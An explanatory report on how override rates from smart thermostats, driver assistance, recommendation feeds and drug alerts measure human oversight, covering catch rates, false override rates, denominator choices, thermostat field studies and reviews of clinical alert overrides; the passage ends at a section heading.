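# What Override Rates in Home and Consumer Automation Reveal About Human Oversight

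## What an override is and what an override rate leaves out

Many products in homes, cars and phones now act without waiting for an instruction, and most let the user overrule them. An *override* is a user's act of stopping, reversing, replacing or dismissing what an automated system did, proposed or warned of. Software records most overrides, so companies and researchers can count them. The count is often the only available evidence of whether people really supervise a product, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, mostly for arithmetic reasons.

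*Human oversight* means that a person monitors an automated system and can notice and correct its errors in time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring as observing a system's behaviour against relevant benchmarks, and intervention as the action a person takes when monitoring reveals a risk. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets similar requirements for high-risk AI systems, which do not include most household gadgets. In the European Commission's consolidated text, the people overseeing such a system must be able to monitor its operation and to "disregard, override or reverse the output".

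An override button meets only the second of those demands. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast a checklist audit, which might confirm that a stop button exists, with a test of whether overseers detect faulty outputs and override them accurately. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), likewise reserves the word "effective" for human involvement that has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. An override rate provides more evidence than the checklist but less than the test, because it shows that people use the button but not whether they use it at the right moments.

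### Overriding in four kinds of product

A smart thermostat sets heating and cooling based on a schedule, the household's past habits or, in some utility programmes, a signal from the power company at hours of peak demand. The user overrides it by setting another temperature. Partial driving automation (SAE Level 2) steers and controls speed at the same time, while the driver must watch the road and remain responsible. The driver overrides it by steering, braking or switching it off, which is called a *takeover*.

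Recommendation feeds on video and social media services choose and rank what each person sees. A user overrides the feed by changing one of its defaults, such as ranking by predicted interest or playing the next video automatically. Health alerts are warnings that appear on a patient's watch or phone, or in the software a doctor uses to write prescriptions. *Reducing Alert Fatigue by Sharing Low-Level Alerts With Patients* describes how prescribing software interrupts the clinician when a new prescription poses a threat to the patient. The clinician overrides the alert by dismissing it and carrying on.

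The alert differs from the other three because it is meant to correct the person. Someone who resets a thermostat or takes the wheel is correcting the machine, but a doctor who dismisses a drug warning has already acted and is rejecting the machine's correction. This difference makes most comparisons between products unreliable. Very few overrides of a driving system may point to automation complacency, meaning that people check a system less because it has usually been right. Very many overrides of health alerts may point to alert fatigue, a lasting fall in appropriate responses that comes from exposure to many alerts. Neither pattern is proof of neglect, since a driver may seldom take over because the car seldom errs, and a doctor may dismiss nearly every warning because nearly all of them are pointless.

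### The four possible outcomes

To get further, an evaluator has to sort each occasion by two facts: whether the system's output was right, and whether the user accepted it. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, build their analysis of AI advice on these four cells, under the names correct adherence, wrong overriding, wrong adherence and correct overriding. In plainer words:

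| | User accepts | User overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Output right** | Good output kept | Good output lost (false override) |
| **Output wrong** | Error missed | Error caught |

The table gives three rates. The *override rate* is the number of overrides divided by the number of occasions when an override was possible, so it uses the whole right-hand column. Those occasions may be counted in events, days, alerts or miles, and the rate can't be interpreted unless its publisher says which. The *catch rate* is the share of the system's wrong outputs that users override, and uses only the bottom row. The *false override rate* is the share of the system's correct outputs that users override, and uses only the top row.

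Other papers use different terms for the catch rate and the false override rate. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study in which language models do the overseeing, uses "hit rate" for the catch rate and "false-alarm rate" for the false override rate. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses "over-reliance" for when users accept incorrect advice and "under-reliance" for when they reject correct advice. Over-reliance as a share of wrong outputs is therefore 100% minus the catch rate.

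A high catch rate proves little on its own, since a user who overrides everything catches every error. *Beyond Accuracy* illustrates its terms with a 99% hit rate and a 58% false-alarm rate. An overseer with those rates would catch almost every error but also reject more than half of the good work. Judging whether oversight is good therefore requires both rates.

The table has to be read differently for health alerts, because the system's output is itself a warning. The right output is a warning the person needed.

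| | User heeds the warning | User dismisses the warning |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning needed** | Harm averted | Danger ignored |
| **Warning not needed** | Needless change of plan | Nuisance cleared away |

The most worrying outcome for a car or a thermostat is a missed error, which is counted as an acceptance and so never enters the override count. For an alert, it is a needed warning that someone dismissed, a false override in the terms above, which is counted together with the dismissed nuisance alerts. A safety reviewer therefore looks first at the catch rate for a car and at the false override rate for an alert. McCoy, Thomas and colleagues (2015), in *Clinical Decision Support Alert Appropriateness*, complained that most studies had evaluated only the overrides that were appropriate or justifiable, and proposed a dashboard for judging the alert and the response to it together. Even a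 full version of the table omits warnings that the software should have given but didn't, because there was nothing for anyone to dismiss.

### One override rate, two very different users

The three rates are tied together by one equation. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false override rate. Out of *N* outputs, *eN* are wrong and users override a share *c* of them. The other (1 − *e*)*N* are right and users override a share *f* of those. Adding the two groups and dividing by *N* gives the override rate *r*:

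*r* = *e*·*c* + (1 − *e*)·*f*

Suppose a system takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are wrong. One user overrides 9 wrong actions and 21 good ones. Another overrides 1 wrong action and 29 good ones.

| | Errors caught | Good actions overridden | Override rate | Catch rate | False override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 9 of 10 | 21 of 990 | 3% | 90% | 2.1% |
| Second user | 1 of 10 | 29 of 990 | 3% | 10% | 2.9% |

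Each user overrode 30 of 1,000 actions. If a company published only this 3% rate, readers couldn't tell whether a user was supervising carefully or letting nine in ten errors go by.

The equation also shows why the two users look so alike. When a system rarely makes errors, *e* is small, so the catch rate has little effect on the override rate, which mostly reflects false overrides. If 1% of actions are wrong, a fall in the catch rate from 100% to zero lowers the override rate by only one percentage point. If the first user stopped catching errors and changed nothing else, the override rate would fall from 3% to 2.1%, and an analyst might well attribute the drop to the user becoming more comfortable with the product.

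An override rate doesn't measure whether people override the right recommendations, even when errors are common. In an example from Schoeffer and colleagues, an AI system makes ten recommendations, seven right and three wrong, and a person overrides three of them, for an override rate of 30%. The final decisions are all correct if the person overrides the three wrong recommendations, but only 40% are correct if the person overrides three right ones.

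Override rates for alerts can mislead in the same way. Suppose, in another invented example, that two clinics each receive 1,000 warnings, of which only 100 are needed. Staff at the first clinic dismiss 890 of the 900 unneeded warnings and 10 of the needed ones. Staff at the second dismiss 820 unneeded warnings and 80 needed ones. Both clinics have an override rate of 90%, but the first ignores 10% of the needed warnings and the second ignores 80%.

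*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how overrides can divide between wrong and right advice. In its experiment, 240 people judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced, with advice from an AI model. The researchers chose the listings so that the model was right on exactly 75% of them. Participants overrode wrong advice in 9.7% of all trials and right advice in 20.8%, for a total override rate of 30.5%. The catch rate was therefore about 39% (9.7 out of 25) and the false override rate about 28% (20.8 out of 75), so participants were only a little more likely to override wrong advice than right advice.

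Half of the participants also saw the model's separate verdicts on the photographs and on the technical specifications. Their catch rate was 35.8%, against 41.9% for the others. Their final judgements were still 2.2 percentage points more accurate, though the experiment was too small to confirm that difference. They had agreed more often with the model, which was usually right. A product team that tracked only accuracy would have seen a slight improvement and no sign that users were letting more errors through.

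Signal detection theory, the psychology of how people tell a signal from noise, distinguishes *sensitivity* from the *criterion*. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who look for inaccurate and unfair outputs. Sensitivity is the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, and the criterion is how much evidence someone wants before objecting. Changing the criterion raises or lowers the catch rate and the false override rate together, while better sensitivity widens the gap between them. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that the usual measures, accuracy and agreement with the AI, do not reveal whether a design has shifted the criterion.

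The standard measure of sensitivity is *d′* = *z*(*c*) − *z*(*f*), where *z* turns a proportion into the matching point on a normal curve. Someone who overrides at random has a *d′* of zero. The first user in the 1,000-action example scores about 3.3 and the second about 0.6. Ten errors are too few to estimate either score precisely, but the difference between the two is large.

Even a better supervisor can leave more mistakes than the system would make alone. With nobody intervening, the system in the example gets 10 actions wrong. If every false override spoils a good action, the first user ends with 22 bad outcomes (1 missed error and 21 spoiled actions) and the second with 38. Schoeffer and colleagues prove a general limit that if people override more than twice the share of outputs that are wrong, final accuracy must be lower than the system's accuracy alone. They count all mistakes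 equally, but mistakes in a home or a car are rarely equally harmful. A needless tap on the brake delays the car by a second or two, while a missed error may kill someone. The first user's overrides reduce total harm if a missed error does more than about 2.3 times the harm of a false override (21 divided by 9). For the second user, the threshold is 29 times.

### Why logs usually stop at the override rate

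A thermostat can store the time and size of every manual change, and a car can store every press of the brake, but neither records whether the setting or the steering was right at that moment. The log therefore supplies only *r*, which leaves three unknowns in the equation.

If *r* is lower than the error rate, users must be missing some errors. For example, if tests show that 10% of outputs are wrong and people override only 2% of outputs, they catch at most a fifth of the errors, even if every override targets a wrong output. When *r* is at or above the error rate, as in the 1,000-action example, the catch rate could be anything from zero to 100%.

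Reviewing the overrides afterwards shows what share of them were justified. A reviewer who examined all 30 overrides of each user would find that the first user was right 9 times and the second once. This review can't measure the catch rate, because the missed errors are among the 970 actions that nobody touched. The reviewer has to sample those as well, and few of them are errors. A random sample of 100 untouched actions has only roughly a 63% chance of including any of the nine errors the second user missed. Testers can avoid the search by planting known errors and counting how many the user catches.

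Some overrides also correct errors by luck. Someone who turns up the heating because a guest feels cold may undo a faulty setting without noticing the fault. *Beyond Accuracy* addresses this by recording whether an overseer that rejects an error also names the criterion the output violated. Consumer products seldom collect a reason for an override, and a reason picked from a menu in a hurry may not be the real one.

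To tell which outputs were wrong, the evaluator needs a standard from outside the log. In the used-car experiment, three independent automotive experts set the right answer for each listing without seeing the AI's advice. For a driving system, the standard may be the lane markings and the distance to the next car. For a drug warning, it may be the judgement of clinicians who review the patient's record.

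Catch rates are harder to measure when the right output is a matter of taste. If a temperature counts as wrong whenever the user changes it, then users catch every error by definition and the catch rate is meaningless. The same problem arises when an analyst treats every video a person skipped as a bad recommendation and every video they watched as a good one. Evaluators can avoid this by setting the standard beforehand, for instance by asking people what temperature range they want, or what they would like to see less of, and comparing the outputs with their answers. The result still depends on the standard chosen, since someone may want fewer gambling videos on reflection and still watch each one that appears. Langer, Lazar and Baum raise the same difficulty for AI regulation, where fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. Evaluators can still report a catch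 rate in such cases, as long as they name the standard they used.

### The order of the checks

It makes sense to start by defining an override and an occasion for one, since every later figure depends on that choice. A smart thermostat's override rate, for example, could plausibly be calculated per event, per day or per household. An evaluator then has to find out whether the overrides were right, which clinicians can do for health alerts by reviewing the records. The evaluator also has to examine the long stretches in which users do nothing, which in driver assistance means checking attention between takeovers, and confirm that the control does something. That is a real doubt with recommendation feeds, where changing a setting may leave the content much the same.

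If users turn out to be neglecting the task, the company needs to find out why before choosing a remedy, because fatigue from too many alerts and complacency about a reliable machine need different fixes. It can then plant errors to measure directly what share of them users catch, and repeat the test after a design change to see whether the change helped. The company can decide how much of the error-catching to leave to users only after it has these results, whether those users are at home with a thermostat or approving the actions of an AI agent.

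## Choosing what to count: smart thermostats

A thermostat switches the heating or air conditioning on and off to keep a room close to a *setpoint*, the target temperature. A smart thermostat also follows a *schedule*, a list of setpoints for different times of day, such as 68°F in the evening and 62°F overnight. When someone changes the setpoint by hand, on the wall or in a phone app, the thermostat starts a *hold*, which suspends the schedule. On devices from ecobee, a Canadian manufacturer whose customers can donate their data to research, a hold can last two hours, four hours, until the next scheduled change, or indefinitely.

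A demand response event adds a change that the household didn't schedule. Electricity is hardest to supply on hot afternoons, when many air conditioners run at once, so utilities pay customers to let them raise the cooling setpoint for a few hours. *Smart Thermostat DR Gets a Makeover* (Liddell, Austin and Chakraborty, 2026) describes one such programme in Sacramento, where the municipal utility calls at most 15 events a summer, each lasting up to four hours. The thermostat manufacturers decide how much to raise the setpoint, and customers can turn it back down at any time.

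How to count overrides isn't obvious even when the log is complete. If someone sets an indefinite hold on 1 June and doesn't touch the thermostat again until September, the log shows one override, but the schedule was suspended all summer. That household will rank among the most accepting of automation if an analyst counts button presses, but among the least if the analyst counts hours on hold.

### One log, four override rates

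The choice of denominator matters just as much. In an invented example, a utility has 100 homes in its programme and calls ten three-hour events during a 90-day summer. Forty homes override at least once, for a total of 130 overrides. No home overrides more than once per event, and on average the override comes halfway through.

| Occasions counted | Overridden | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Homes | 40 of 100 | 40% |
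| Home-events (one home in one event) | 130 of 1,000 | 13% |
| Event hours | 195 of 3,000 | 6.5% |
| Days in the summer, across all homes | 130 of 9,000 | 1.4% |

All four figures are correct. A utility that wants to know how many homes will drop out of tomorrow's event needs the 13%. The 6.5% is closer to the share of the cooling reduction that the utility loses. The 40% shows how widespread objections are, but it can only rise as the summer goes on, so a long programme will look worse than a short one even if people behave the same way in both. The 1.4% is nearly meaningless, because 80 of the 90 days had no event to override.

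### 1.7 overrides a day in California

Two randomised field experiments show how widely real figures can differ. In *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022) tested whether smart thermostats save energy in ordinary homes. Recruiters signed up 1,385 California households at malls, markets and festivals in 2012 and early 2013. A random half were offered a free Honeywell smart thermostat, and 73% of that half ended up with one. The other half kept the thermostats they had.

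Over 18 months, the new thermostats lowered electricity use by an estimated 0.09% and raised gas use by 1.70%. Neither figure differed significantly from zero. Engineering models had predicted savings of 1.3% on electricity and 4.0% on gas. The gas result contradicts the models, but the electricity result does not rule out the predicted saving, since its standard error allows for a saving of almost 4%.

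The researchers examined nearly four million system records from 372 of the homes to find out what had happened. Almost every household had programmed a schedule, typically on the day of installation, and the usual setpoints were in line with the US Department of Energy's advice. But users overrode their schedules an average of 1.7 times a day, mostly to settings that used more energy.

Brandon and colleagues conclude that this behaviour explains the missing savings, but their evidence is suggestive at best. When they grouped households by how they used the device, those with efficient schedules used 8 to 19% less gas than the control group. They found no savings on electricity, and none among households whose overrides tended to reduce energy use. If overrides were the main reason for the missing savings, that last group should have saved energy. Households also chose how to use the device,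 so the comparison can't establish a cause, as the researchers warn.

Some of the 1.7 overrides a day were planned, not objections to the schedule. A few households scheduled a heating setpoint of about 55°F in the morning, which in effect turned the heating off, and turned it back up by hand when they got home. The log records this as an override every evening.

### 5% of days in Ontario

*Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices* (Blonz, Palmer and colleagues, working paper 2021; published in the *American Economic Journal: Applied Economics*, 2025) studied people who already owned an ecobee thermostat in Ontario, where most households pay more for electricity at busy times of day. In August 2019, ecobee invited 1,319 of 2,133 households, chosen at random, to switch on a feature that raises the cooling setpoint by 1 to 4°F during the most expensive hours, from 11 a.m. to 5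 p.m. on weekdays.

The feature raised the setpoint by an average of 1.68°F in the homes that activated it. Their air conditioners ran for 7.3 fewer minutes in each peak hour, 88% less than in the control group. Ontario's summers are mild, so this saved only 22 to 29 Canadian cents a day. The rise in the setpoint disappeared during an override, but overrides occurred on only about 5% of summer days, so they had little effect on the total saving.

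The 5% figure covers all 2,133 households over two summers, but only about 370 of them ever had the feature running, and people were mostly overriding their own schedules. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often people rejected the feature.

Of the 2,133 households, 1,649 (77%) overrode at least once. This is compatible with households overriding on only 5% of days. If every household had an independent 5% chance of overriding on any given day, 77% of them would have done so within 29 weekdays. The data span roughly 120 weekdays, long enough for nearly every household to have overridden at least once at that rate. Almost a quarter never did, which suggests that some households override habitually and others hardly at all.

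The count also misses the households that objected most strongly. Blonz and colleagues wanted to isolate reactions to the peak hours, so they counted an override only if no hold was already in force at 10 a.m. that day. A household that had put its thermostat on indefinite hold in June would therefore register no overrides all summer. Switching the feature off is also an override, and a more lasting one than turning the temperature down for an afternoon, but the count excludes the 76 households, out of about 1,150 enrolled in the wider software update, that did so by later moving the savings setting to its lowest level. Another 100 or so had chosen that level when they enrolled.

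### Which differences explain the gap

The Californians appear to have overridden their thermostats 34 times as often as the Ontarians (1.7 times a day against 0.05). A third dataset helps show how much of this difference comes from the counting rules. Kane and Sharma (2019), in *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics*, analysed records from about 27,000 ecobee thermostats, looking most closely at people who lived alone. They used the same brand as the Ontario study but counted overrides almost as broadly as the California study.

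| | Brandon and colleagues | Kane and Sharma | Blonz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes counted | Any temporary change by hand | Any change by hand | Lowering the cooling setpoint, with no hold on at 10 a.m. |
| Hours | All | All | 11 a.m. to 5 p.m. |
| Days | All days, mostly July to January | All days, all year | Weekdays, July to September |
| Homes | Volunteers given a thermostat | Owners with at least ten changes on record | Owners who donated their data |
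| Result | 1.7 a day | 0.9 a day | 5% of days |

The 0.9 changes a day can be narrowed to roughly those that fit the Ontario definition. If people spread their changes evenly over 17 waking hours, about 0.32 a day would fall between 11 a.m. and 5 p.m. Counting only the 58% of cooling-season changes that increased energy use leaves about 0.18. Kane and Sharma also found that more than half of all manual changes altered a setting the same person had made by hand earlier. Excluding those leaves fewer than 0.1 a day, or less than one day in ten.

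This rough calculation treats the three shares as independent, and the 10 a.m. rule removes only some of the repeat changes. On the other hand, manual changes in these data peaked in mid-morning and in the evening, so the midday share was probably lower than an even spread implies. The result is close enough to 5% to suggest that most of the gap between the override rates comes from the definition rather than from users in Ontario being more patient than users in California.

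The definition of an override can't explain why savings persisted in one experiment but not the other, since neither team used its override count to measure energy use. The results differ partly because the California team compared a smart thermostat with an old one over the whole day and year, while the Ontario team compared two groups that both had smart thermostats, during the hours when the new feature was active. On the 18 days when the California utility asked its customers to save power, the smart thermostats there also cut electricity use, by about 4%.

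Prices may also have mattered. Blonz and colleagues point out that the California households paid the same price at all hours, which gave them no special reason to put up with a warm afternoon. In Ontario, the control group paid the same varying prices as everyone else, so the experiment didn't test the effect of prices. The Sacramento programme offers some evidence, because customers who paid an extra 50 cents per kilowatt-hour during events cut their use by 0.98 kilowatts on average, compared with 0.74 for the rest. The difference was largest in the last hour. Liddell and colleagues caution that the utility had mostly picked customers who already used little power on summer afternoons. They also report no override rate, so the extra saving might have come from switching off other appliances.

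The 2012 Honeywell mainly followed a schedule the user had written, while the ecobee feature changed the setpoint automatically. The samples also differed. To activate the Ontario feature, people had to name their electricity supplier and confirm that they were on time-of-use prices, and most of those invited never reached that step. The savings estimate applies to the minority who did, who may well have been unusually interested in their energy bills. No study has varied these factors one at a time, so nobody can say how much of the difference in savings each one explains.

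### Overrides during demand response events

Demand response events give a clearer denominator for override rates, because each event has a known start time and duration. *A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response events* (2021) covered 6,389 thermostats in North America in the summer of 2019. The average event began at about 3 p.m. and lasted three hours, and the overall override rate was 12.9%.

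That rate can't be applied directly to other programmes, because override rates depend heavily on event length. Kane and Sharma cite a pilot in Worcester, Massachusetts, in which 10% of participants overrode or opted out of a three-hour event and up to 30% did so in an eight-hour one. Pathak, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments*, cite what appears to be the same pilot when they state that up to 30% of households override during events. They omit the eight-hour length, so a reader would assume that the figure applied to an ordinary event of three or four hours.

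Besides event length, the 2019 study found three strong predictors of overriding: outdoor temperature, how often the occupants normally change their setpoint, and their previous experience of events. The Ontario data show the same effect of heat on ordinary days. Overrides occurred on more than 6% of days when it was above 80°F outside and on 2.8% of days when it stayed below 70°F. A cool summer or a group of customers who rarely touch their thermostats will therefore make a programme look better than it is. A utility has to compare the weather and the customers' habits before it compares the override rates of two programmes.

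### Do overrides lose half the savings?

Papers on demand response often repeat the claim that overrides eliminate nearly half of the potential reduction in load. *Who Programs Their Thermostat and How?*, a 2026 study of California homes by Méndez, Meier and colleagues, cites two earlier papers for it. One is a 2021 study by Huchuk and colleagues of how people override their ordinary schedules. The other, by Kane and Sharma, contains no such estimate and reports that its dataset had too few events to draw conclusions from. It does support another claim in the same sentence of the 2026 study, that larger temperature changes bring quicker overrides.

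A likelier origin is *Quantifying the Impact of Override Behavior on a Summer Demand Response Program*, a conference abstract by Wildstein, Craig and Vaishnav about 403 ecobee thermostats in a Southern California Edison programme in 2019. The researchers combined participation records with models of indoor temperature and electricity use, and estimated that overrides halved the cooling savings. The losses grew with the length of the event. After 160 minutes, the enrolled homes were using more power than they would have without the programme.

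The heat that builds up in a house before a late override explains that last result. By the third hour, the rooms have warmed by several degrees. An air conditioner that has to bring them back to the normal setpoint runs harder than one that has kept them there all afternoon. A late override can therefore use more energy than the hours it cancels would have saved, which is one reason the number of overrides is a poor guide to their effect.

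The estimate of one half applies to one programme and one way of measuring the loss. The same abstract reports that overrides reduced the programme's *reliability value* (roughly, how far it helps the grid avoid shortages) by only 10%. The published paper, *Participant Overrides Can Halve the Reliability Value of Direct Load Control Programs* (2023), found that overrides had little effect on reliability value when events lasted one hour, but could remove 60% of it when they lasted three or four hours. The 2019 study of 6,389 thermostats found a much smaller loss of load reduction, of the same order as its 12.9% override rate. "Nearly half" is a reasonable figure for some long events, provided it is reported with the event length and what was lost.

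An evaluator also cannot infer overrides from savings that fade during an event. In Sacramento's four-hour events in 2024, the average reduction per home was 1.32 kilowatts in the best hour and 0.34 in the worst. Liddell and colleagues give two causes. Some customers get too hot and turn the temperature down. In other homes nobody touches the thermostat, but the house eventually warms up to the higher setpoint and the air conditioner starts again. The second cause would make the savings fade even with an override rate of zero.

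### What people feel before they override

Thermostat users have an advantage over most people who supervise automation, because they can feel the result. Blonz and colleagues put a number on this. For each household they took the average setpoint for that weekday and hour in July 2019 as the preferred temperature, *T*\*. Every five minutes they compared it with the actual indoor temperature, *T*, and averaged the twelve differences in each hour:

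discomfort = *M* × average of |*T* − *T*\*|

*M* is 1 if a sensor detected movement in the home during that hour and 0 if it didn't, so discomfort is 0 when the home is empty. Someone who prefers 72°F and spends an hour at 74°F has a discomfort of 2 degrees.

In the 2018 data, from before the new feature existed, discomfort stayed fairly low for hours, rose quickly in the minutes before an override, and then fell slowly as the air conditioning cooled the home. Movement in the home also rose just before the override, so some people had evidently just walked into a warm house. Others had been home while it gradually heated up.

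Kane and Sharma found a similar link between the size of a change and the speed of the response. Half of the people who corrected the temperature by 2°F did so within about 30 minutes of the previous change, compared with about 15 minutes for a correction of 8°F. They infer discomfort from the size of the correction, but people don't always know what temperature will suit them. About half of the users they studied made one further change within an hour of the first, and another fifth made several.

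Pathak and colleagues collected direct evidence of motives by sending short surveys to the phones of adults in 20 households in Colorado and Massachusetts, some at random moments and some just after a thermostat change. The surveys covered anything that might affect comfort, including fans, windows and clothing. Of the 220 answers that gave a reason, 118 mentioned being too hot or too cold, 19 mentioned another person and one mentioned money. A survey about actions would mostly miss people who left the thermostat alone to save money, so these answers don't prove that prices are irrelevant.

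The researchers sorted the answers into twelve kinds of motive, none of which was a malfunction. The closest of their published examples is the reply "Didn't set it right", which they filed under "unsure" and which may refer to the person's own mistake. This fits how demand response works, since the utility intends the house to get warmer during an event. A customer who turns the temperature down is opting out of the arrangement for that afternoon, not correcting an error by the thermostat. People usually override an ordinary schedule because they came home early, have been exercising or disagree with whoever set it.

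Real faults do occur, such as a sensor in direct sunlight or a schedule in the wrong time zone. People will notice these if they make the house uncomfortable, but they have no such signal for a fault that only wastes energy. In Ontario, only the third of households that were most often at home had measurable discomfort from the new feature, while air conditioners ran less in every group. The reverse error, cooling an empty house all afternoon, would bother nobody until the bill arrived, and a monthly bill doesn't show which afternoon the energy was wasted. *The Impact of Climate Change*, an analysis of smart thermostat data, provides similar evidence. Among households in the same city, those that let the thermostat choose between heating and cooling responded less to swings in outdoor temperature, and their heating use stayed high. A thermostat log is therefore good evidence of what people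 find uncomfortable but provides very little basis for estimating a catch rate.

### Years without a change

Thermostat logs mostly record people doing nothing. Méndez and colleagues followed 1,263 California homes with ecobee thermostats from 2017 to 2025. They classed 63.4% as passive, meaning that these households used only the three factory schedules (Home, Sleep and Away), with little difference in temperature between them. The group's setpoints didn't drift over the nine years, even in 2020, when the pandemic kept people at home. Media platform users leave default settings alone in much the same way.

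The researchers suggest several reasons, including a confusing interface, the effort of predicting when one will be at home, and satisfaction with the result. Their data can't distinguish between these. The data also don't show that the passive households never intervened, because the study tracked schedules and setpoints but not temporary holds, so a family could keep the factory schedule for nine years and still turn the heating up by hand every evening.

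Another 3.2% of households kept the three factory schedule names but set their own winter temperatures, about 65°F at home, 60°F for sleeping and 58°F when away. These people had clearly thought about the settings, perhaps once, and then left the thermostat to run. A year without overrides looks the same in the log whether the household chose its settings carefully or never opened the menu.

Kane and Sharma kept only homes with at least ten manual changes on record, which was sensible for studying how people make changes. But their average of 0.9 a day therefore excludes homes where nobody intervenes, and including those homes would lower it.

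### Choosing and reporting a denominator

These studies suggest a short procedure for anyone who has to produce an override rate or judge one:

1. Decide what the figure is for. To forecast the next event, use homes per event. To judge whether people accept a feature, use only homes and hours in which the feature was running.
2. Write down what counts as an override before looking at the data. Include people who opted out in advance, switched the feature off or were already on hold, or report them beside the main figure. Keep changes to the user's own earlier manual setting separate.
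3. Leave out occasions on which nobody could have overridden anything, such as days without an event or hours when the device was offline. If there are motion sensors, give the rate for occupied homes as well, because people who are out feel no discomfort.
4. Report both the rate per occasion and the share of households that ever overrode, with the length of the study. The pair shows whether overriding is common to everyone or concentrated in a few homes.
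5. State how long the overrides lasted and, where possible, how much of the intended effect they removed.
6. Give the weather, the event length and the rule for including households, since each can move the rate without any change in how people behave.

Under these rules, the Ontario result would read roughly like this: on 5% of summer weekdays, someone lowered the cooling setpoint between 11 a.m. and 5 p.m. with no hold in force at 10 a.m., and 77% of the 2,133 households did so at least once in two summers.

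## Checking whether overrides were right: health alerts

Responses to drug warnings are easier to check than changes to a thermostat, which are mostly a matter of taste. A patient's record contains allergies, test results and past prescriptions, so a pharmacist can review it months later and judge whether the doctor should have heeded the warning. Researchers have done such reviews for two decades. People who get a health warning at home, from a watch or a glucose monitor, leave a much less complete record of what they did next.

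### How a drug alert fires and gets dismissed

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) describes the prescribing software in 36 primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. When a doctor enters a prescription, the software checks it against the patient's other current medicines, using about 5,000 drug-interaction rules. If it finds a match, it shows a warning with a recommendation, such as to avoid taking the two drugs together. Minor warnings don't interrupt doctors, and doctors can't override warnings about life-threatening combinations. When an interaction is less dangerous than that but could still cause serious injury, they can cancel the prescription or override the warning by picking a reason from a short list: they will monitor the patient, they will adjust the dose, the patient has already tolerated the combination, there is no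 reasonable alternative, or "other".

Other alerts compare the prescription with the patient's allergies, kidney function or age, with the usual dose, or with drugs that do the same job. A formulary alert suggests a different drug that the hospital or insurer prefers.

The rules that trigger alerts are often much broader than the danger. At a large hospital in Alabama, an allergy alert fires if the new drug belongs to the same class as the one the patient reacted to, or to a wider group of related substances, so prescribing codeine to a patient with a recorded morphine allergy triggers a warning. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, counted 101,492 allergy alerts there in 2023. The prescribed drug exactly matched the recorded allergy in only 9.7% of them.

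Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, studied alerts in a Seoul emergency department that appear as text beside the order and require no response. A doctor overrides an alert by leaving the order unchanged. If the doctor deletes the order, the alert is logged as heeded, but many doctors then entered the same prescription again. The researchers counted an identical prescription for the same patient within 48 hours as an override. They reviewed 382 alerts, 200 logged as overridden and 182 as heeded. By their definition, 355 were overrides, so at least 155 of the 182 alerts logged as heeded (85%) led to no lasting change in the prescription.

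### How reviewers judge an override

Researchers can't review every override, so they take a sample, and how they choose it affects the results. Slight and colleagues had 14,966 overrides of interaction alerts and sampled 496, eight chosen at random from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates. Their results describe prescribers who override often and may not hold for the average prescriber. Park and colleagues chose 20 alerts that doctors often overrode and left out interaction alerts, so their results don't describe the hospital's alerts as a whole.

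The next step is to write criteria for each type of alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that researchers usually based their criteria on guidelines and the experience of doctors, pharmacists and nurses. Slight and colleagues considered it appropriate to override a warning about a skin cream or eye drops, but not one about prescribing sildenafil (Viagra) with nitroglycerin, because together they can make blood pressure fall sharply.

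Reviewers then open the patient's record, partly to see whether the doctor did what they promised when choosing a reason for the override. Slight and colleagues set a deadline for each test: three days for methotrexate, two weeks for digoxin, and twelve weeks for lithium. They had accepted 121 overrides in which the doctor promised to monitor the patient as recommended, but the doctor ordered the test in time in only 43 of them (35.5%).

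Slight and colleagues rated 338 of the 496 overrides (68%) as appropriate before checking whether doctors had done what they said they would. Doctors had done so in 214 of those 338 cases. If an override counts as appropriate only when the doctor follows through, the share falls to 43% (214 of 496).

Finally, a second reviewer judges some or all of the cases independently. Researchers usually report the result as Cohen's kappa, κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

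κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the reviewers agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Complete agreement gives a κ of 1, and chance agreement gives 0. The studies in Poly and colleagues' review report very high values, from 0.79 to 0.97. In Seoul, κ was 0.47 for whether the alert was relevant and 0.28 for whether the doctor responded correctly.

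The correction matters most when nearly all cases get the same label. The Seoul reviewers called 93% of the alerts irrelevant. Two people who applied that label at random, at the same rate, would agree on 86% of cases. A κ of 0.47 then corresponds to agreement on about 93% of cases, which is high but less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

Even a very high κ shows only that reviewers applied the same criteria in the same way. Two studies seem to have used the same interaction alerts. Slight and colleagues' study covered 24,849 of them from 2009 to 2011, and doctors overrode 60.2%. The other study covered all types of outpatient alert over the same three years. Interactions made up 15.8% of its 157,483 alerts, or about 24,900, and doctors overrode 60.2% of those too. Yet Poly and colleagues list the share of appropriate interaction overrides as 68.2% in Slight and colleagues'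 study and 12% in the other. The samples differed, and presumably the criteria did too, which makes an appropriateness rate hard to interpret without knowing the criteria behind it.

### Override and appropriateness rates by type of alert

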